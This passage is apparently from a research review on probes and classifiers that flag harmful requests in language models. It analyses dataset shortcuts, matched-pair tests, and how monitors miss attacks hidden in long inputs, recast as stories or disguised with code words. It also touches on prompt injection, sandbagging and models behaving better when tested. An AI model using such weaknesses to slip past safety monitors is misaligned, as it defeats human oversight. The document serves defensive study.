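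When prompted to classify requests as malicious or benign, all three models got at least 99.2% of AdvBench right. The probes may not have had access to the same information, though, since a model may work out whether a request is harmful only when told to. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests this by adding a classification instruction to the input before the probe reads the activations. The instruction made probes for malicious inputs work better across datasets. The gain remained when the instruction had no attack-related vocabulary, so the probes were not just picking up alarming words in the instruction.

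### Keeping the phrasing and replacing the harm

To find out what the probes were using, Wang and colleagues edited the malicious prompts. They told a language model to replace dangerous terms with harmless words that looked or sounded similar, and to keep the grammar and length the same. One example in the instructions changes "bomb" to "book". If the edit removes the harm, the correct label changes to harmless while the phrasing stays the same.

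On Gemma, three kinds of classifier that had scored 99.0% on familiar data scored 23% to 30% on these cleaned prompts. The correct label was now "harmless", but the classifiers still flagged 70% to 77% of the prompts as harmful.

A probe usually gives a cleaned prompt, with the dangerous terms removed, the same label as the original, so something other than those terms was enough to produce that label. The Naive Bayes comparison could not have shown this, because it didn't test the probes.

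Wang and colleagues then had a language model paraphrase the cleaned prompts to change their sentence patterns. Accuracy rose to 82.7% for the linear classifier and 90.2% for a small neural network, so the original phrasing seems to have caused most of the false alarms. But these prompts are all harmless, so a probe that flagged nothing would also score well. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts in the same way would show whether the probe can still detect harm in the new phrasing.

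The cleaned prompts are also an imperfect test, because replacing a noun doesn't always remove the sign of bad intent. A reader of "Explain how to build a book without the police finding out" might suspect that "book" is a code word. Attackers do use such substitutions. Some called chemical reagents "food flavorings" to get past Anthropic's classifiers. So some of the cleaned prompts may have been flagged for good reason. People could check this by labeling a sample of them without seeing the originals.

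### Harmless requests with alarming words

The opposite edit keeps the alarming words and makes the request harmless. XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too much, has 250 prompts of this kind, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful counterparts, such as "How can I kill a person?" Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

They attribute these false alarms to trigger words. But many XSTest prompts are questions, so a probe trained on harmful questions and harmless commands might flag them because they are phrased as questions. Adding harmless questions without trigger words to the test would separate the two explanations.

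*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows what happens when the training data include both kinds of prompt. The study trained probes on XSTest itself, so an alarming word such as "kill" appeared in both classes. When testing on XSTest, it held out each group of prompts that shared the same sort of alarming wording. It also tested the probes on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous but come from a different source:

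| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes clearly used something that the text classifier didn't. But the comparison favors the probes, because the text classifier had to learn the meaning of every word from 450 prompts, while the language models had already learned it from vast amounts of text. A pretrained sentence encoder would be a stronger baseline. On OR-Bench, Llama's lead over the text classifier shrank to 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

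The probes rarely flagged requests unrelated to danger. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a developer who tested only on such prompts would see almost no false alarms. The scores also shifted between datasets, so a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. One such contrast is between adapting a malicious program for an attack and analyzing it after one. Schwarz trained probes on five models to separate AdvBench from Alpaca and set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts. The main test used 70 pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request had the same topic and a similar form:

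| Measure | Result across the five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on AdvBench and harmless XSTest prompts | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC on the matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests in the pairs flagged | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests in the pairs flagged | 69–99% |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83–93% |

The harmful request usually scored higher than its harmless partner, so the probes were not simply detecting topics. But a harmless request on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another, so a single threshold worked badly. Even a new threshold, chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the others, had an average error rate of 23% to 33%.

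Unlike Wang and colleagues, Schwarz found few false alarms on XSTest. The training data may explain the difference. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of instructions, so a probe trained to separate them is less likely to associate questions with harm. However, the low false-alarm rate on XSTest did not reliably predict performance on the matched pairs.

Text classifiers trained on the same data also did worse on the pairs, so the problem isn't specific to activations. New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca didn't use it well.

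### Deleting the predictive words

A more drastic test deletes the words that best predict the label. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that deleting them reduced the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The paper concludes that the probes depend on surface cues and describes them as sophisticated keyword counters.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is worse than random. If the AUROC is 0.10, reversing every score would give 0.90, so the probe's output still separates the two groups well, but in the wrong direction.

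A reversal like this can happen when the deleted words outweighed other features. Suppose malicious prompts score 3 on average, with 5 from alarming words and −2 from everything else, and harmless prompts average 0. Deleting the alarming words lowers the malicious average to −2, below the harmless one.

Keyword counting therefore explains the result only in part. A classifier that only counted keywords would give every prompt the same score once the keywords were removed, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The probe's AUROC was below 0.10, so it must also respond to some other difference between the groups. One possibility is that deleting the keywords left more gaps in the malicious prompts than in the harmless ones.

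Deletion also changes what the correct answer should be. If "bomb" is deleted from "How do I build a bomb?", the remaining text is no longer a harmful request, and a perfect detector of harm would stop flagging it too. A large drop shows that the probe relied on the deleted words, but those words may be what made the request harmful. The paper's other test avoids this problem by comparing malicious and harmless prompts that use the same vocabulary. Standard probes had weaknesses on that test too, and training on contrasting pairs improved the results in a small pilot study.

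*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, another workshop paper, found a smaller effect for probes that monitor a model's own behavior, specifically sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behavior, such as certain system prompts or written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting.

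### Requiring more than one piece of evidence

If a single alarming word can trigger a probe, one remedy is to require evidence from more of the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that does this for conversations about biological and chemical weapons, running while the model is writing.

They started from the probe by Cunningham and colleagues, which averages scores over the last 16 tokens and gives the most suspicious stretches the most weight in training. He and colleagues made two changes:

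- The training score for an exchange is the average of its K highest-scoring windows, with K = 8. A harmful exchange needs several high windows, and a harmless one needs even its most suspicious windows to stay low.
- In harmless exchanges, training also penalizes large differences among the scores of suspicious windows. This discourages sudden jumps at a single technical term.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method improved the true-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. AUROC rose much less, from 0.974 to 0.982 for Llama 3.1 8B on the biological test sets.

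It is less clear that the gain comes from ignoring keywords. The windows overlap, so several can contain the same word. Suppose a disease name takes up four tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −2. A 16-token window that contains the whole name averages (4 × 10 − 12 × 2)/16 = 1. If the name is in the middle of a long text, 13 windows contain all of it, so the eight highest windows also average 1, which is above the usual threshold of zero. One name can therefore still provide all the "multiple" evidence, although the penalty makes training less likely to produce such a probe.

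He and colleagues tested the effect of keywords directly with 448 harmless prompts. They combined 64 terms associated with biological weapons with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and geography questions. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary test sets, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The new probe's AUROC was 1.53 points higher than the earlier probe's on Llama and 2.66 points higher on Qwen3 8B, and the new probe ranked second overall on both models. It still gave false alarms on questions about how to progress in a game about spreading a virus.

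He and colleagues argue that better data alone won't solve the problem, because the earlier probe still raised false alarms even though its training data contained many harmless conversations about biology. This is a fair objection to blaming everything on the training set, but harmless conversations on the same general subject provide a weaker contrast than pairs of harmful and harmless conversations that share the same terms.

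Another experiment in the paper changes the surface of the text but keeps its meaning. The researchers encoded prompts with five ciphers, one of which replaces each letter with another. Llama couldn't read the ciphers at first, and the probe's AUROC was 0.61 to 0.64. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to read them, the same probe, with no further training, scored 0.97 to 0.99.

A word classifier trained on plain English would find almost no familiar words in the encoded prompts. The probe must therefore respond to something the model works out from the text. That could be the user's aim or the decoded keywords, so the experiment is stronger evidence against dependence on spelling than against dependence on vocabulary.

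### Format as a partial input

Format can predict a label even when the subject and wording vary. One example comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Developers care about it because a model that recognizes tests might behave better during them. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from user prompts and taken the probes' success as evidence that models represent the difference.

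Benchmark questions also look different from user prompts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by testing four kinds of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe learned from only the benchmark questions and the ordinary user prompts, with similar lengths in both groups. A second probe learned from all four kinds. The table gives the share that each probe classified as an evaluation:

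| Test prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked prompt format almost perfectly. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone but without the benchmark layout barely changed it, so the probe responded to structure more than style.

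Some of its errors are debatable. An opening line such as a casual remark between friends gives little sign that it comes from a test, and Devbunova describes these lines as an approximation. A person might also reasonably mistake a multiple-choice question for an evaluation, even if it started as a user's request. The experiment shows that the standard probe's high score wasn't evidence of more than format recognition, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of being tested.

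The second probe's success is also open to question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the probe as recovering a genuine signal of context, but its training and test prompts came from the same four groups. The probe could have learned to recognize the dialogue collection, or the style of the language model that rewrote the user prompts. Testing it on prompts from a fifth and sixth source would show whether it had learned anything more general.

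*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a more demanding version of this comparison. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads. The standard way to train a probe is to compare the moment after the agent reads the injected text with other moments in the same attacked conversations. These moments also differ in position and length, and a classifier using only seven measurements of those differences reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

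The researchers then added harmless examples that matched the attacks. Some were the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and others had a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that format no longer predicted the label. To separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier, they trained the same new classifier on both the old and new data. These are the median results across six models, in applications that appeared in training:

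| Share flagged | Standard probe | New classifier, old data | New classifier, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack format | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 97% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. False alarms also fell on the harmless instructions to human readers, which no probe had trained on, so the new classifier had learned more than how to recognize the added examples.

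The standard probes had also learned part of the real signal. They flagged most attacks and most of the same moments without the injection, but they tended to rank the attacks higher, with a median AUROC of 0.87, far better than chance.

In applications absent from training, the new classifier flagged only 6% of the moments without an injection and 10% of the harmless notices. But it caught 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of this loss comes from the threshold, because Kale and Vishwanath found that the new classifier's scores were lower overall in new applications. The new classifier still ranked plain-text attacks above the matching harmless moments better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

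## Where the comparison with natural language inference fails

A hypothesis-only score of 67% on SNLI was alarming because the label should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. Prompt-only and response-only scores on safety data need a different interpretation, which depends first on what the label means.

### When the label needs two conditions

An inference label describes how two sentences relate. A response label often combines two conditions instead: the request was harmful and the model complied.

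Suppose the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time:

| Request | Model | Share of examples | Response label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | complies | 25% | harmful |
| Harmful | refuses | 25% | not harmful |
| Harmless | complies | 25% | not harmful |
| Harmless | refuses | 25% | not harmful |

A classifier whose only input is whether the request is harmful is always right on harmless requests and right at best half the time on harmful ones. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Always answering "not harmful" also scores 3/4, so the request seems useless.

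AUROC, by contrast, is well above chance for a classifier that knows only whether the request is harmful, even though the data contain no artifact. Every positive example has a harmful request. Two-thirds of the negatives have a harmless request and rank lower. The other third also have a harmful request, so they tie with the positives, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83. A classifier that knows only whether the model complied gets the same score. If the label instead recorded whether the two halves matched (both yes or both no), either half alone would score 0.5.

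If a condition holds for every positive example and for a share q of the negatives, predicting from that condition alone gives an AUROC of 1 − q/2. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 53% of prompts were labeled malicious and 3.66% of responses were harmful. If every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, q would be (53 − 3.66)/(100 − 3.66), or 51%, and the prompt label alone would give an AUROC of 0.74. Researchers should compare a prompt-only classifier with a reference value like this as well as with 0.5. Any AUROC above the reference value must come from more detailed information, such as which topics a model tends to refuse.

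*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset with this structure for models that read both images and text. Each group of four examples pairs a safe and a hazardous photograph with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. On both models tested, the best probe given only the image or only the text had an AUROC of 0.833, as the calculation predicts. Probes given both the image and the text scored 0.980 on one model and 0.954 on the other.

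Ranking the examples within each group gives a clearer comparison. A text-only probe must give the same score to both requests to act, so it can rank the unsafe example first at most half the time. Probes given both the image and the text ranked it first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups. A similar test for response labels would compare only answers to the same prompt, so a prompt-only classifier would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The corpus of Mishra and colleagues would allow this test, since 491 of its prompts drew a harmful answer from some but not all of the seven models.

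Even a high full-input score on such a label is weak evidence that the language model combined the two parts. Zhang and colleagues also ran the image and the text through each model separately and gave a linear probe both sets of activations. The probe ranked the unsafe example first in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups. When a label needs two conditions, a linear probe can rank the right examples first just by adding up the evidence for each. Adding fails on labels that depend on a match, such as the nine code-word pairs described earlier.

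### Could an annotator label this part alone?

Some responses are harmful whatever the user asked, and a response-only classifier can correctly flag them. A high partial-input score is easier to interpret if we know whether a careful annotator could assign the label from the same partial input.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on simple color statistics from the images in several safety benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware. No annotator could use the colors of a photograph to judge whether a request is safe, so these scores come from artifacts in the benchmarks.

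Zhang and colleagues also paired harmless and harmful requests about the same photograph, then replaced the photograph with a plain gray image. A probe still separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.965, and 0.976 on the pairs that contained none of 80 hazard-related words. They call this a shortcut, and it does make the pairs useless for testing whether a model uses the photograph. But if an annotator could also recognize the harmful requests without the photograph, the probe may simply have detected harm.

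Researchers can test this by showing annotators only the response, measuring how often they reproduce the original labels, and comparing that rate with the classifier's on the same examples. If the classifier does much better than the annotators, it is probably using something other than the harm itself.

The annotators' scores also need a reference point, because people disagree even when they see both the prompt and the response. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. The reported agreement rate implies that both marked 93 of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked. Annotators who see only the response are unlikely to agree more closely.

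Whether annotators can judge a response without its request can vary within a dataset. From the response alone, an annotator can label most refusals "not harmful" and recognize explicit instructions for a weapon, but would have little basis for judging "Yes, that sounds like a good idea". Reporting the response-only score separately for these kinds of response would be more informative than one overall number. Even where annotators succeed, the classifier may be using a different cue, such as an opening "Sure!", so matching their score doesn't show that it detects harm the way they do.

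### Cues from writers and cues from sources

SNLI's cues arose because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. In many safety datasets, the cues arise because a researcher takes harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, so any difference between the collections predicts the label.

For example, every AdvBench prompt in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* ended with a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. This difference alone separates the two sources with an AUROC above 0.99, so the study removed final punctuation from every prompt before training its probes. The two collections happened to follow different punctuation conventions, which were unrelated to anyone's idea of a harmful request.

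*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of combining sources on a much larger scale. Of the 17 datasets in the main test, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for these 11 the source determines the label. A classifier using activations from Llama 3.1 8B identified a prompt's source dataset 89.1% of the time.

When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a linear probe's AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Among the held-out sets of harmful requests, the Llama probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

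Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, since a gap of 12.5 points remained across five datasets that contained both classes. The method may also have caused some of the drop in AUROC. Each held-out dataset had its own probe, and pooling scores from 17 probes can lower the AUROC if their scales differ.

Fomin then tried seven standard corrections, such as giving some examples more weight. The best raised accuracy on held-out datasets by only 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This makes sense because harmfulness helps identify a dataset in which every prompt is harmful. A training method can't easily separate harmfulness from dataset identity, so better data is a more promising remedy.

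Safety data written by language models is closer to SNLI. The training set used by Cunningham and colleagues had about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about making biological weapons. Claude models wrote all the prompts, following written rules about permitted and restricted content. A model asked for thousands of harmful and harmless prompts may produce different patterns in each group, as happened with model-written inference data.

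Cunningham and colleagues had some protection against this because they varied the prompts with translations, ciphers and jailbreak templates, and their test set included inputs from human attackers. Stock phrases specific to Claude would be less useful on such inputs.

The two origins call for different checks and remedies:

| | Text written to fit a label | Sources joined together |
|---|---|---|
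| Typical cues | stock phrases, added details | punctuation, layout, length, subject |
| How to find them | train a partial-input baseline, then test it on text written under other instructions | hold out whole datasets |
| Remedy | collect the text first and label it afterwards | use sources that contain both classes, or match harmful and harmless texts by topic and format |

Matching texts can bring back the problem of writing to fit a label. Schwarz, for instance, had language models write the matched pairs and reviewed each one by hand. This removes differences between sources, but the models may still have produced patterns of wording specific to the harmful texts. Training a text classifier on some pairs and testing it on others would help detect these patterns.

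### A useful monitor and a claim about the model

The 2018 studies examined whether a good score showed that a model could do inference. For a company that only wants to flag harmful conversations, a cue that reliably accompanies harm can be enough, even if it does not show how the language model represents harm.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* illustrates the difference. It summarizes each prompt's activations either by taking the highest value of each entry across the prompt's tokens or by using only the last token. Probes trained on the two summaries both had an average AUROC of about 0.99, but their directions were about 73° apart, which is close to perpendicular. Removing the last-token direction from the activations barely affected detection with the highest-value summary. Either probe could work as a monitor, but neither result identifies the feature that the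 language model uses.

A cue helps a monitor only while it continues to accompany harm. People who want to evade the monitor will change their wording, and ordinary use also differs from the training data. Kramár and colleagues tested this with probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

| Type of attack | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
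|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside long inputs | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages over all tokens. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each one, and the rolling version takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, read the text and gave a verdict.

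For the long inputs, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or within a large amount of code. The attention probe missed 88% of these attacks. It also flagged none of the harmless long inputs, so it was flagging few long inputs of either kind. The harmful text was still there, but the probe could no longer detect it among so many other tokens. A failure like this doesn't show that the probe had relied on an artifact, and a partial-input baseline on short prompts would not have predicted it.

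Training on long inputs solved this problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling probe did nearly as well after training only on short inputs. Neither change helped much with requests rewritten as stories. Both probes still missed more than a third of these attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of them, so they were also hard for a classifier that read the text.

A probe can also get a low miss rate by flagging almost everything. One probe caught every attack in the long inputs, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

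### When harm is rare

Harmful conversations are a tiny share of ordinary traffic, unlike any of SNLI's three labels, so even with a low false-positive rate, most flagged conversations are harmless.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful and a monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and the monitor raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. If it catches 80 of the harmful conversations, its precision is 80/(80 + 999), or 7.4%. Catching all 100 would raise this only to 9.1%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate.

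AUROC can hide large differences at these low false-positive rates. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* gives the first two columns below for its own probes and three existing classifiers. ShieldGemma, like WildGuard, is a language model trained to judge safety, and Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The last column applies the calculation above:

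| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% | 9.1% |
| The study's probes, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% | 7.4% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% | 5.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 3.0% |

ShieldGemma's AUROC is only 0.06 below WildGuard's, but it catches less than a third as many harmful prompts.

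Partial-input baselines should also be evaluated at a low false-positive rate. In the example with two conditions, the classifier given only whether the request was harmful had an AUROC of 0.83. It cannot distinguish the positives from the third of the negatives that also have a harmful request. To keep its false-positive rate at 1%, it could flag only 3% of the harmful requests, chosen at random, so it would catch 3% of the harmful responses. A classifier given both halves of the input could catch all of them. The difference in AUROC, 0.83 against 1, greatly understates what the second half contributes to a monitor.

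A small gain in AUROC from activations can likewise accompany a larger gain in the share of harmful requests caught. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines monitors for AI agents. On new requests, adding activations to a baseline of observable features raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.943. With false positives limited to 5%, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 62.3% to 70.7%, still below the study's target of 80%.

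### Why the baseline is still worth running

The best evidence that the lesson of 2018 carries over comes from a comparison in which the text classifiers saw the whole prompt. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of detecting harmful requests from activations, across 15 open models. They trained three text classifiers on the same examples, one using weighted word counts and two using a small sentence encoder.

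The test prompts were harmful and harmless requests rewritten with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak templates, so cues specific to the training sources should have been less useful. The prompt labels also didn't depend on a missing response, so the two-condition calculation can't explain the text classifiers' scores.

On every model, the word-count classifier ranked requests by harmfulness more accurately than the original Latent Guard did at the last token of each request. Linear probes and small neural networks did about as well as the classifiers that used the sentence encoder, so the activations of models with up to 32 billion parameters gave the probes no clear advantage over a small text model.

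Activations just before the response did better. They caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But these activations may reflect a planned refusal more than a judgment about the request.

To separate the two, the researchers looked at prompts on which two models disagreed. Suppose that a text classifier ranks the prompts refused by model A above those that A answered, with an AUROC of 0.7. Model B did the opposite on every one of these prompts, so the same scores have an AUROC of 0.3 for B's refusals. The test statistic is

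AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

which is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0 here, and zero for any score that ignores which model is answering. With a separate probe for each model, a positive value means that the scores follow each model's own decisions. The probability that a model would begin its reply with a refusal gave a value of 0.45 to 0.49.

By this measure, activations at the end of the request were largely independent of whether each model refused, while activations just before the response followed the refusals. Across the 38 methods, those that improved more on the refusals also tended to follow the model's decision more closely. Much of the improvement came from responses that hedged or refused in words the automatic refusal check had missed.

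A monitor that follows the model's decision to refuse is least useful when the model is fully willing to answer a harmful request. The equal scores at the end of the request don't prove that probes and text classifiers use the same features, and activations from larger models might add more. But without these comparisons, the rise from 32% to 44% would have looked like evidence that the activations revealed harm the model had missed.
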